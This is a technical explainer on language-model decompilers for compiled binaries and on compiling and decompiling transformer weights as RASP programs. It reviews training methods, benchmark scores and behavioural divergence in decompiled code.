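# What neural decompilers for binaries teach about translating neural network weights into programs

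## Compiled programs, network weights and what a decompiler does

A compiler turns source code, written in a language such as C, into a *binary*, the machine code that a processor executes. A decompiler translates machine code back into source code. People who need to understand a program often have only the binary, because the vendor, or whoever wrote the malware, did not release the source. *Classical decompilers*, such as Hex-Rays and the US National Security Agency's free tool Ghidra, use rules and program analysis. *Neural decompilers* are machine-learning models, now mostly large language models, that learn the translation from examples. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *SoK* and found 18 language-model methods in leading venues and recent preprints, all from 2024 or later.

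Neural networks raise a similar difficulty. A network's behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, and nobody can read those numbers the way they read a program. Some researchers therefore want a *weight decompiler*, a model that takes a network's weights and returns a program meant to compute the same function. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a program binary and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. How much binary decompilers can teach us about decompiling weights depends on how well that comparison holds.

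### What a compiler discards

When a C program is compiled, a preprocessor deletes the comments and expands abbreviations, the compiler proper translates the result into assembly language (a readable notation for machine instructions), an assembler encodes the assembly as ones and zeros, and a linker connects calls between separate parts. Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries*, describe source code as having an algorithmic channel, which fixes what the program does, and a natural-language channel of names, comments and layout, which helps people follow it. A processor uses only the algorithmic channel, and compilation removes most of the natural-language one. The binary may keep a table of function names, called the symbol table, but vendors often strip it to save space and hinder analysis. Compilers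 can also change the program by optimising it, at levels from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive). At the higher levels, they may unroll loops, copy short functions into the places that call them and drop code that has no effect.

The pair below simplifies an example that Al-Kaswan and colleagues took from an open-source C project. The function returns an identifier stored with a network socket, or zero if there is no socket.

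```c
/* Source code, simplified */
unsigned int socket_id(struct socket *s)
{
    if (s == NULL)
        return 0;
    return s->id;
}
```

```c
/* Ghidra's version of the stripped binary, simplified */
uint FUN_00100d30(long param_1)
{
    uint result = 0;
    if (param_1 != 0)
        result = *(uint *)(param_1 + 4);
    return result;
}
```

The logic is intact in the second version, but a reader learns only that the function reads a number four bytes past some address. Ghidra generated the function's name from its address in the binary, and the socket structure and its named field are gone. Output like this is called *pseudo-C*. It looks like C but has placeholder names and types, and it often does not compile.

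Decompiling can also change the structure of loops. *LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows a function that checks whether any two numbers in an array are closer together than a threshold. The source has two nested `for` loops. Ghidra's version has a `while` loop inside an endless `do` loop, pointer arithmetic in place of `num[i]`, and a return type, `undefined4`, that does not exist in C. The threshold has also moved from the third parameter to the first.

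No decompiler can be sure of undoing all this, because many source programs compile to the same binary. A compiler will usually emit the same instructions for `i += 1` and `i++`, and renaming every local variable leaves the machine code unchanged. Kohli and colleagues therefore describe the practical goal as a functionally equivalent program that people can read.

Equivalent code may look quite unlike the original. *CF-GKAT* (2024), a paper on checking control flow (the order in which a program's steps run), describes a test on a number-factoring function from the GNU Coreutils. The researchers masked the function's individual statements, compiled it and decompiled it with Ghidra. After some manual cleanup, the result had three more `goto` jumps than the source, but their checker confirmed in a fraction of a second that the two were equivalent.

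A classical decompiler first turns the bytes back into assembly. It translates the instructions into an intermediate form, traces how control and data flow through them, and infers variables and types. It then matches patterns in the flow graph to constructs such as loops and conditionals, and prints pseudo-C. Kohli and colleagues say these tools preserve low-level behaviour well but are brittle on heavily optimised or obfuscated code. *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023), however, reports that the tools may miss part or all of a function when a program computes its jump targets at run time, and that modern decompilers do not guarantee that their output behaves as the binary did.

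Neural decompilers replace the rules with a learned translation. In the *end-to-end* design, the model translates machine code (in practice, assembly) directly into source. In the *refinement* design, it rewrites the pseudo-C produced by a classical tool. In both designs, the model can use what it learned from its training code to infer sensible names, which no analysis of a stripped binary could derive. It can also guess wrong, and Kohli and colleagues warn that the code can look flawless but subtly change the program's behaviour.

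### The transformer, and a program for it

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (letters, words or pieces of words) and represents each position by a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, each layer adding its result to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention head computes a score for every pair of positions, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and gives each position the weighted average of what the others hold. Between the attention layers sit multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. If *x* is the matrix of vectors, one head computes, as Lindner, Kramár and colleagues write it in *Tracr* (2023),

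softmax(*x* W_QK *x*ᵀ) · *x* W_OV

where the softmax is the step that turns scores into shares. The matrix W_QK determines which positions a head draws on and W_OV what it copies from them. The entries of these matrices, together with those of the MLPs and of the tables that first turn tokens into vectors, are the weights.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its values are either sequences as long as the input or square tables over the input's positions. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every entry, correspond to MLPs. The operations `select` and `aggregate` together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and returns a true-or-false table with one row per query and one column per key. For each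 row, `aggregate` then averages the values in the columns marked true. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This program reverses a sequence:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1;
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==);
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens);
```

For the input `star`, `tokens` is s, t, a, r; `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3; and `length` is 4 at every position. The first line computes the opposite position for each place in the word, giving 3, 2, 1, 0. The second line compares these numbers with the indices and marks the matches, and the third collects the letters.

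| Position | `opp_index` | s (0) | t (1) | a (2) | r (3) | `reverse` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | F | F | F | **T** | r |
| 1 | 2 | F | F | **T** | F | a |
| 2 | 1 | F | **T** | F | F | t |
| 3 | 0 | **T** | F | F | F | s |

Every row has a single T, so `aggregate` has nothing to average and passes the letter through.

Even `length` takes an attention head, because each position starts with no information about the others. RASP puts a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else, averages over the whole sequence and inverts the result. For `star`, the average is 1/4, so the length is 4. The program needs two layers with one head each, one for `length` and one for `flip`. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of this size to reverse sequences, and the best reached 99.99% accuracy. One-layer transformers averaged 23.1%.

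### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues could compute how many layers and heads a program needs, but did not specify the weights. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, generates these weights. It first traces the program into a graph with one node per operation. The user fixes the vocabulary and maximum input length beforehand, so each node can take only finitely many values, and Tracr lists them. Tracr then assigns each variable its own block of the residual stream. By default, the block has one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest.

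With the variables laid out like this, the weights follow almost mechanically. The subtraction in `opp_index` becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table. Its first layer detects which pair of length and index is present, and its second outputs the result. The selector `flip` becomes a W_QK matrix with a 1 wherever the values of `opp_index` and `indices` are equal, so matching positions score 1 and all others 0. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, so non-matching positions get almost no attention. The `aggregate` step becomes a W_OV matrix that copies the letter into the output's block.

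Softmax shares always sum to one, even when a row of the selector has no T. Tracr therefore requires an extra token at the beginning of every sequence. In a selector like `flip`, this token scores one half, so it has the highest score in a row only when nothing else matches. The token also provides a shortcut for computing `length`. A head that attends equally to the start token and *w* letters can return 1/(1 + *w*), which is 1/5 for `star`, and an MLP then solves for *w*.

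Tracr assigns the pieces to layers by rules of thumb, sometimes using more layers than necessary, and then assembles the matrices. In an example from DeepMind's documentation, these steps turn the reversal program into a transformer that converts 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1. The process involves no training. A later compiler, *ALTA*, extends the approach to programs with loops.

Weights of this kind are *constructed weights*, which a compiler, a person or a language model sets to carry out a known plan. *Learned weights* come from training on data. Programmers turn a goal into source code, which is then compiled into a binary, whereas training goes directly from an objective to a network, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* describes it. Learned weights may not follow the plan a programmer would have chosen. In the reversal transformer that Weiss and colleagues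 trained, the second-layer head matched `flip` closely, but the first-layer head favoured the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly, so the network had apparently found another way to work out the length.

### Two translation tasks

| | Decompiling a binary | Decompiling weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Machine code, as assembly or pseudo-C | The weights of a network |
| Output | Source code, usually C | A program, for instance in RASP or Python |
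| Correct if | The program behaves as the binary does | The program computes the network's function |
| Training pairs | Existing source code and its compiled form | Programs and the weights a compiler makes from them |

Researchers rarely establish full equivalence in either case, so they measure something weaker. For binaries, the weakest measure is *recompilability*, the share of outputs that compile. *Re-executability* is the share that compile and also pass a fixed set of tests. Tan and colleagues test each decompiled function with a list of assertions and count it only if all of them hold. *Behavioural agreement* is stricter because it requires the same results as the original on every input tried, including inputs outside the fixed tests. A single input that gives a different result counts as a *divergence*.

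For networks, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network predict the same token at every position that counted in training. They accept a program as faithful at 90% or above, so its predictions can still differ from the network's on up to one input in ten.

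Training pairs are far more plentiful for C than for RASP. Tan and colleagues compiled code from a public collection of five million C functions at four optimisation levels, so one source could yield four examples. For RASP, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists one collection of 121 programs generated by GPT-4 and another of 86. Anyone training a model on Tracr's output therefore has to produce programs in bulk first. Compilers cannot be used to produce training pairs for learned weights.

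The idea of a weight decompiler comes from mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers try to reverse-engineer networks. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the field aims to specify a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode. The practical motive is that developers deploy systems they do not fully understand, as they admit in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). With a readable program, people could audit a model for unsafe behaviour and predict where it will fail. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) lists both among the uses of such programs. Huang and colleagues add a more technical reason. Existing methods often extract *circuits*, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, but a circuit usually holds only for inputs of a particular length and form, while a program describes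 the algorithm for inputs of any length.

Friedman and colleagues tried to get such programs by constraining the network before training so that every part of it could be converted into Python afterwards. Their best program for reversing a sequence, a task that takes three lines of RASP, still had 1,893 lines, or 713 after automatic pruning.

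## LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile: language models trained on pairs of source and binary

Researchers treated decompilation as a translation problem before large language models existed. *Using Recurrent Neural Networks for Decompilation* (Katz, Ruchti and Schulte, 2018) used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one token at a time. The researchers complained that the output of existing decompilers is hard to read because it often lacks the idioms programmers use.

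Fu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Neural-based Program Decompiler*, paid more attention to correctness. Their system, Coda, drafts a program as a syntax tree, and another network then predicts which parts of the tree are wrong. Coda changes one part, recompiles the program and keeps the change only if the machine code is no further from the input than before. It recovered 82% of programs on average, against 12% for a plain translation network and 0% for commercial decompilers. However, Fu and colleagues defined the task as finding source that compiles to the same low-level code, which classical decompilers do not try to do. They also assumed that the user knows the original compiler settings.

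Armengol-Estapé, Woodruff and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SLaDe* that both projects worked with short snippets or artificial programs. Their own system, SLaDe, is a transformer with 200 million weights, trained on about four million functions from public repositories. It handles x86 and ARM code at optimization levels O0 and O3. If its output mentions an undeclared type, a separate tool works out a declaration that lets the code compile. SLaDe's output gave the right results on the test inputs for 59.5% of x86 functions at O0 and 52.2% at O3. In one typical failure, it declared a matrix argument as floating-point because most matrices in the training data were.

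Two features of the set-up inflate these scores. SLaDe generated five candidates for each function and kept the first that passed the tests, so the same tests selected the answer and graded it. It also read the compiler's assembly output instead of a binary, and developers rarely release that assembly. In that setting, ChatGPT scored 22.2% at O0. When Tan and colleagues started from binaries of functions in the same benchmark, the newer GPT-4o scored 4.4%.

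### The training recipe

LLM4Decompile (Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to models with between 1.3 and 33 billion weights. It took C functions from ExeBench and compiled each one at all four optimisation levels. Because language models take text as input, a disassembler then turned each binary into assembly. The models were trained to produce the original C function from each assembly listing. They can learn from the four versions of a function that quite different instructions can come from the same source.

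After removing near-duplicates and very short functions, the researchers had 1.6 million pairs from complete executables and 7.2 million from code that compiles but cannot run by itself because its calls to other functions have not yet been linked. They started from DeepSeek-Coder, an open model that could already write C, and trained it on the larger set first. Without this training, DeepSeek-Coder scored zero on every decompilation test. Training the version with 6.7 billion weights took 61 days on eight A100 processors.

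The training itself is next-token prediction. The model receives the assembly and then, at each position in the source, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If tokens 1 to *k* are the assembly and tokens *k* + 1 to *n* are the source, the loss is

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over *t* = *k* + 1, …, *n*.

Only source tokens contribute to the loss. Suppose the model gives the next three, `return`, `0` and `;`, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99. They add 0.11, 0.69 and 0.01 to the loss, so training mainly raises the probability of the `0`. During training, the model always sees the correct preceding tokens, but when it decompiles a new binary it must continue from its own output, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

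This describes the end-to-end design. For the refinement version, Tan and colleagues replaced the assembly with Ghidra's pseudo-C and kept the same loss. Most systems of both designs produce their answer in a single pass, according to *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), although some newer ones check and repair it.

### How well LLM4Decompile did

The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that Tan and colleagues converted from Python to C. The table gives re-executability in per cent.

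| System | Input | O0 | O3 | Average, O0–O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Assembly | 30.5 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| LLM4Decompile, 6.7B | Assembly | 68.1 | 37.2 | 45.4 |
| Ghidra alone | Binary | 34.8 | 14.0 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | Pseudo-C | 47.0 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| LLM4Decompile, 6.7B | Pseudo-C | 74.4 | 42.1 | 52.7 |
| LLM4Decompile, 22B | Pseudo-C | 80.5 | 57.9 | 64.2 |

Refining Ghidra's output beat end-to-end translation at the same model size, with about a tenth of the training data. Ghidra recovers much of the program's logic first, so the model mainly has to produce good C. GPT-4o rated the end-to-end model's code more readable than Ghidra's, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.6.

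HumanEval functions use only the standard C library. ExeBench functions come from real projects and also use types and functions that their programmers defined elsewhere. The end-to-end model scored 18.0% on ExeBench. Half of its errors there were calls to undeclared functions, and another 28% were misused structures. On HumanEval, 64% of the errors were failed assertions.

Scores depended heavily on the training data. A 6.7B model trained only on complete executables reached 26.7% on ExeBench, well above the main model, but only 23.8% on HumanEval. One trained only on the unlinked code reached 37.5% on HumanEval and 6.8% on ExeBench. Each model scored higher on the benchmark that more closely resembled its training data, so a single score is weak evidence of how a neural decompiler will handle unfamiliar code.

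Tan and colleagues also tested their models on binaries deliberately made hard to analyse. Control-flow flattening cuts a function into blocks and runs them from a `switch` statement inside a loop. It reduced the 6.7B refinement model's test pass rate from 52.7% to 5.2%. Ghidra's own pseudo-C passed the tests in 7.9% of these cases, so refining it with the language model made the results worse.

### SK2Decompile: structure first, names second

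LLM4Decompile could also supply wrong names. *SK²Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the source function removes entries from a `Table`. LLM4Decompile recovered the loop but called the data type `_glist` and gave it fields such as `gl_name`. These are *invented symbols*, names that appear in neither the input nor the original source, and a reader has no way to tell them from recovered names.

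SK2Decompile, which has the same lead author, gives structure and naming to separate models. The structure model translates pseudo-C into intermediate code, which is the original source with placeholders for the programmer's own names. For the socket function from the previous section, it would look roughly like this:

```c
unsigned int func1(struct type1 *var1)
{
    if (var1 == NULL)
        return 0;
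    return var1->field1;
}
```

The naming model then replaces `func1`, `type1` and the other placeholders with meaningful names. A script can produce the intermediate code from any source file, so the training pairs need no manual work. The script keeps any name that survives in the pseudo-C, such as `int` or the library function `memcpy`.

If *u* is the pseudo-C, *i* the intermediate code and *s* the source, the design rests on the approximation

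*P*(*s* | *u*) ≈ Σᵢ *P*(*s* | *i*) · *P*(*i* | *u*).

The naming step, *P*(*s* | *i*), does not depend on *u*. Tan and colleagues argue that once the structure is clean, the pseudo-C adds almost no information about names. In practice the system generates one structure and names the identifiers in it, rather than summing over possible structures.

Both models start from LLM4Decompile-6.7B and train on about five million examples with the usual next-token loss. This loss has an obvious weakness for code. A misplaced semicolon, which stops a program from compiling, may cost about as much as a harmless change of variable name. Tan and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning on 50,000 examples, in which a model generates code, a formula scores it and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If *G* is the set of placeholders in the generated code and *T* the set in the true intermediate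 code, the structure model's reward is

- 0 if the code does not compile;
- 1 + |*G* ∩ *T*| / |*G* ∪ *T*| if it does.

The fraction measures how much the two sets overlap. The socket function has four placeholders. If the model leaves out `field1` and uses pointer arithmetic to read the number, the overlap is 3/4 and the reward is 1.75. The overlap term encourages the model to recover structures and fields. For the naming model, the reward comes from an embedding model, which turns a piece of code into a vector. The reward is higher when the vectors for the generated code and the original point in more similar directions, so using a synonym of the original name lowers it only slightly.

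Tan and colleagues measured re-executability on HumanEval and on MBPP, another collection of basic programming problems:

| System | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 56.8% | 47.2% |
| One model, pseudo-C straight to source | 54.9% | 47.5% |
| Two models, next-token loss only | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| Two models with rewards (SK2Decompile) | 69.0% | 59.6% |

Splitting the task and adding the rewards both helped. On HumanEval, nearly all of the improvement came from the structure model, which reached 68.8% before any naming. Scores still fell with compiler optimisation, from 86.6% at O0 to 57.5% at O3.

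These results are for small, self-contained problems. The researchers did not report re-executability on ExeBench, because stripping the binaries breaks the environment that its tests need. They did use GPT-5-mini to compare names on real-world code. SK2Decompile's names scored 4.2 out of 5 on HumanEval and 4.1 on MBPP, but only 2.4 on ExeBench and 3.1 on a set of functions from GitHub. A model can guess the purpose of a textbook exercise much more easily than that of one function from a large project.

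### What the training objectives leave out

The next-token loss, the structure reward and the naming reward are all computed without running the code, so they don't measure what it does. Suppose the structure model writes `!=` instead of `==` in the socket function. The function now returns zero for every valid socket and tries to read from a null pointer when there is no socket. In the next-token loss, this is one improbable token among many. The structure reward is still 2, the maximum, because the code compiles and all four placeholders match.

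A reward for passing unit tests would catch this error. Tan and colleagues considered one, but they judged that writing tests and recreating the environment of real-world programs would often be too complex and take too much work. They therefore run the decompiled code only during evaluation, on a fixed list of tests, and code that passes them can still behave differently from the original on other inputs.

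### A common test of eight decompilers

The scores developers report for their decompilers are hard to compare. Kohli and colleagues counted 53 metrics in 22 papers. For their comparison, published in October 2026, they chose 500 C functions of varying difficulty from ExeBench. They compiled each function for nine processor architectures at five optimisation levels (O0 to O3, and Os, which favours small programs), with and without symbols. This produced 45,000 samples.

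The evaluation covered seven systems, one of them in two versions. An output counted as callable if it compiled together with the code that calls the function, which requires the right name, arguments and return type. This is stricter than ordinary recompilability. Readability is the change in an automatic score relative to Ghidra's pseudo-C, so a negative number means the model's code scored as less readable than Ghidra's.

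| System | Input | Callable | Re-executable | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Pseudo-C | 64% | 58% | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | Pseudo-C | 47% | 35% | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | Pseudo-C | 53% | 33% | +0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | Pseudo-C | 42% | 26% | +0.10 |
| DeGPT | Pseudo-C | 30% | 25% | +0.31 |
| SCCDEC | Assembly | 18% | 7% | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | Assembly | 14% | 5% | −0.47 |
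| Nova | Assembly | 9% | 3% | −0.29 |

Agent4Decompile's code was clearly the most often correct, and it was the only system that used compiler errors and test runs to repair its code. Its readability gain was among the smallest, probably because the repairs add defensive code that helps the program compile but makes it harder to read. FidelityGPT and SK2Decompile produced more readable code that was correct less often.

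SK2Decompile's 33% is less than half its HumanEval score. The functions in this test come from real projects, most of the architectures were absent from its training data, and its input was pseudo-C from Ghidra, whereas it was trained on output from IDA Pro. Unfamiliar architectures explain only a small part of the gap, since it scored just 39% on x86-64, the architecture it was trained on.

Agent4Decompile, FidelityGPT and DeGPT use general-purpose models with no special training in decompilation. Kohli and colleagues ran all three on Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, to make the comparison fair. General models in a good pipeline matched or beat specialised ones. The comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026, so its scores are not an upper limit.

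### Architecture, optimisation and stripping

The two versions of LLM4Decompile show most clearly what pseudo-C contributes. The table gives re-executability by architecture.

| Architecture | LLM4Decompile, assembly | LLM4Decompile, pseudo-C | SK2Decompile | Agent4Decompile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 22% | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| x86-32 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 68% |
| AArch64 | 4% | 29% | 36% | 63% |
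| RISC-V 64 | 5% | 13% | 19% | 61% |
| ARMv7-A | 3% | 29% | 35% | 61% |
| ARMv8-A, 32-bit | 3% | 28% | 35% | 61% |
| ARMv7-M | 2% | 21% | 29% | 40% |
| ARMv8-M | 2% | 22% | 28% | 41% |
| MIPS32 | 3% | 30% | 37% | 66% |

The assembly version was trained on x86-64 and is close to useless on any other architecture, even the 32-bit form of the same processor family. The pseudo-C version still works on most of them. Each architecture has its own instructions and registers, but Ghidra has rules for each and produces similar C for all of them, so the language model can apply what it learned on x86-64. Kohli and colleagues call pseudo-C a portability layer.

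It does not remove every difference. All four systems did poorly on ARMv7-M and ARMv8-M, which are common in small connected devices and use a compact instruction set called Thumb-2. The two trained systems that read pseudo-C did even worse on RISC-V, where Agent4Decompile lost little.

Pseudo-C also helps when the architecture stays the same. In a smaller experiment, Kohli and colleagues gave Gemma 4 different representations of 50 stripped x86-64 functions, each compiled at O0 and O2. Re-executability averaged 6% from raw bytes, 25% from assembly and 47% from pseudo-C. Ghidra's internal intermediate language gave only 8%, although it is also independent of the architecture, so portability alone was evidently not enough. The model benefited from input that resembled the C it had already learned.

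Every leading system was less accurate on code compiled with optimisation. Between O0 and O3, re-executability fell from 64% to 54% for Agent4Decompile, from 42% to 30% for SK2Decompile and from 32% to 25% for LLM4Decompile with pseudo-C. Most of SK2Decompile's drop occurred between O0 and O1. Results at Os were close to those at O2.

The trend reversed on an even stricter measure, whether the output recompiles to exactly the original bytes. SK2Decompile's output did so in 13% of cases at O0 and 23% at O1, probably because an optimising compiler reduces different ways of writing the same logic to the same instructions, whereas at O0 small differences in the source remain in the binary.

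Stripping the symbols had little effect on three of the systems. Agent4Decompile went from 59% to 58%, FidelityGPT stayed at 35%, and SK2Decompile, which was trained on stripped binaries, rose from 33% to 34%. LLM4Decompile with pseudo-C dropped from 29% to 23%, and its readability advantage over Ghidra fell from 0.19 to 0.01. Its developers had worked with unstripped binaries, so it may have relied on names that stripping removed.

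### Languages other than C

For a test of other languages, Kohli and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 translate 50 of the C functions into C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada, and confirmed that the translations passed the original tests. They compiled the results for x86-64 and gave the pseudo-C to Gemma 4, with one chance to correct compiler errors. The model had to recover either the original language or an equivalent C program. These are the shares that passed the tests:

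| Language of the source | Recovered in the same language | Recovered as C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | – |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| Go | 16% | 7% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

Ada was the only language in which most of the model's outputs failed to compile. After the correction round, at least 94% of the outputs in C++, Go, Rust and Fortran compiled. But in C++ and Rust, more than 80% of the outputs compiled with the wrong signature, so the test program could not call them. Most of the Fortran programs ran but gave wrong answers. A developer who looked only at recompilability would have concluded that the model handled Rust better than C.

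For every language except Go, the model did better when it wrote C. Ghidra's output is C-like whatever the source language, so a model that must return Rust also has to translate that output back into Rust. Go and Rust binaries also contain machinery that C lacks, such as Go's scheduler and automatic checks on array bounds, which the model could not turn into plain C. Pseudo-C therefore raised re-executability over assembly by only 16% when the model had to recover C from programs in the other languages, compared with 64% for programs written in C.

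## Decompile-Diverge: code that passes its tests and still behaves differently

A re-executability score depends on the test inputs, and a function in ExeBench may have only ten tests. In September 2026, Liu, Raff and Micinski introduced Decompile-Diverge, a check that replaces the fixed tests with inputs generated from the original function. They ran it on eight neural decompilers, one of them in two versions, and on Ghidra and Hex-Rays. Some code that had passed every test behaved differently from the original. On functions from real projects, LLM4Decompile's output agreed with the original less often than the pseudo-C that the model was supposed to improve.

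### How the check works

Decompile-Diverge needs a runnable copy of the original function, but no list of correct answers. It first generates a driver, a small program that turns a string of bytes into arguments, calls the function and records what happens. For the socket function from the first section, a driver could use one byte to decide whether to pass a null pointer and the rest to fill in the socket structure.

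A fuzzer then collects inputs by repeatedly running the original function on slightly altered inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. Finally, the decompiled function replaces the original, and the driver runs it on the same inputs. Decompile-Diverge compares the return values and a limited part of memory, including global variables. It checks memory because many C functions deliver their results by writing to an address that the caller supplies.

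The decompiled code counts as a match if it behaves the same as the original on every input. A different result, a new crash or a hang counts as a divergence.

The decompiled code for `decode6` passed all ten shipped tests, but on 100 generated inputs it matched the original on only 70 in one case and 66 in another. If the ten tests were a random sample of the same inputs, code that is right 70% of the time would pass all of them with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At 66%, the probability is under 2%. In a large benchmark, a few wrong programs will pass by luck, but wrong programs can also pass because the tests never run some branches of a function. *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) measured test coverage for 120 functions with ten tests each. On average, the tests covered 82% of the lines and 75% of the branches.

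### How often passing code diverges

Across three benchmarks, 12,133 decompiled functions passed all their tests, but 4.9% of these functions diverged on the generated inputs. In 77% of the divergences, the output changed without a crash, so a user would have had no warning. The table gives the divergence rate among test-passing functions for two of the benchmarks.

| System | Design | HumanEval | ExeBench |
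|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Classical | 2 | 1 |
| Hex-Rays | Classical | 1 | 5 |
| DeGPT-Qwen | Refinement | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Refinement | 1 | 6 |
| SK2Decompile | Refinement | 4 | 6 |
| LLM4Decompile | Refinement | 7 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | End-to-end | 5 | 5 |
| SLaDe | End-to-end | 4 | 3 |
| Nova | End-to-end | 13 | 10 |

GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose language model with no special training in decompilation. Across the pooled benchmarks, every refinement system diverged more often than the classical tool whose output it rewrote. The classical tools had flaws too. *Bin2Wrong* (Yang and Nagy, 2025) used fuzzing to look for semantic errors in decompilers that produce C. It found 48 new bugs and led to a major redesign of one commercial tool, Binary Ninja.

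On benchmark functions, passing the tests is usually a good sign that the decompiled code behaves like the original. Of 15,379 outputs checked with both the shipped tests and the generated inputs, 3.9% passed the tests but diverged on the generated inputs. Another 1.2% failed a test but matched on every generated input, so the generated inputs also miss some errors that the tests catch.

Hu, Wang and Leach reached a similar figure with a different method. They had a language model repair Ghidra's output and kept the first version of each function that passed ten tests. They compared that version with the original using symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out the conditions under which a program follows each path. A solver then searched for an input that met the conditions for a path in each program and made their results differ. If it found one, they ran both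 programs on that input to confirm the difference. This exposed divergences in 4.5% of the repaired functions, compared with 2.4% for fuzzing that did not analyze the code.

One of their examples is a check that a request stays within a buffer. It can be written in these two ways, with all the numbers stored as unsigned 32-bit integers:

```c
/* Original logic */
if (offset > capacity || length > capacity - offset)
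    return -1;

/* Decompiled version */
if (offset + length > capacity)
    return -1;
```

The two versions agree unless the addition overflows. With an offset of 4,294,967,295 and a length of 1, the sum wraps round to 0, so the decompiled version accepts a request far outside the buffer. Ordinary tests won't reveal this, even if they include requests that end exactly at the buffer's edge. A solver can find such an input by working backwards from the condition that the two versions give different answers.

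### Real projects: more code compiles, less of it agrees

The benchmarks mostly contain small functions with simple arguments. Liu and colleagues also took 291 functions from GitHub libraries, which had no ready-made tests. The percentages below are shares of all 291, so code that fails to compile counts against a system.

| System | Compiles | Matches | Diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | 1 |
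| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| LLM4Decompile | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| GLM-5.2, refinement | 80 | 71 | 9 |
| DeGPT-Qwen | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| SK2Decompile | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2, end-to-end | 41 | 28 | 13 |
| Nova | 11 | 3 | 8 |

Ghidra's output almost always behaved correctly if it compiled. LLM4Decompile raised the build rate from 75% to 90%, but behavioural agreement fell from 74% to 62%. Ranking the two by recompilability would therefore favour the decompiler whose output behaves correctly less often.

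Ghidra matched the original on 214 functions. LLM4Decompile matched on 137 of these and failed on the other 77, more than a third. It also matched on 42 functions where Ghidra had failed, and neither tool matched on the remaining 35. A difference this large between the tools would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.002). Most of the divergences were changes in results or memory, and about one in six was a new crash.

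Other researchers have found the same trade-off, though the numbers vary widely. In *D-LiFT*, Zou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested functions from two collections of Linux command-line tools that Ghidra had decompiled without errors. LLM4Decompile introduced errors in 93.2% of them, and the average for the models tested was 44.2%. These figures include code that no longer compiled as well as changes in behaviour, so they are not directly comparable with the 36% that LLM4Decompile lost on GitHub. The mistakes were often small, such as a missing bracket or the wrong variable. *DecompileBench* (2025) reports that decompilers based on language models produced more understandable code than commercial tools, but their functional correctness was 52.2% lower.

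### Vulnerabilities that disappear

People often decompile software to look for security holes, so Liu and colleagues tested 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, each with an input known to crash the original. Faithfully decompiled code should crash on the same input, because the bug is part of the binary's behavior.

LLM4Decompile's output compiled but no longer crashed for 25 of the 287 vulnerable functions (8.7%, 95% confidence interval 6.0% to 12.5%). Only 183 of its outputs compiled, so about one in seven of those that could run had lost the crash. End-to-end GLM-5.2 lost the crash in 11 of its 66 outputs that compiled. Hex-Rays lost three crashes, and Ghidra lost none.

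A very small change in the decompiled code can remove a crash. Suppose a program stores a length in 8 bits, so 256 wraps to 0 and the program allocates too little memory. If the decompiler declares the variable as a 32-bit integer, the code looks more natural and the overflow no longer happens. A model might also add a null-pointer check that the original programmer forgot. An analyst who tests the recompiled code would then conclude that the program is safe, even though the binary people are running can still be attacked.

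Checking that the crash remains is also not enough to test faithfulness. In another 10 of LLM4Decompile's 183 compiled outputs, the crash remained but a result or a global variable had changed.

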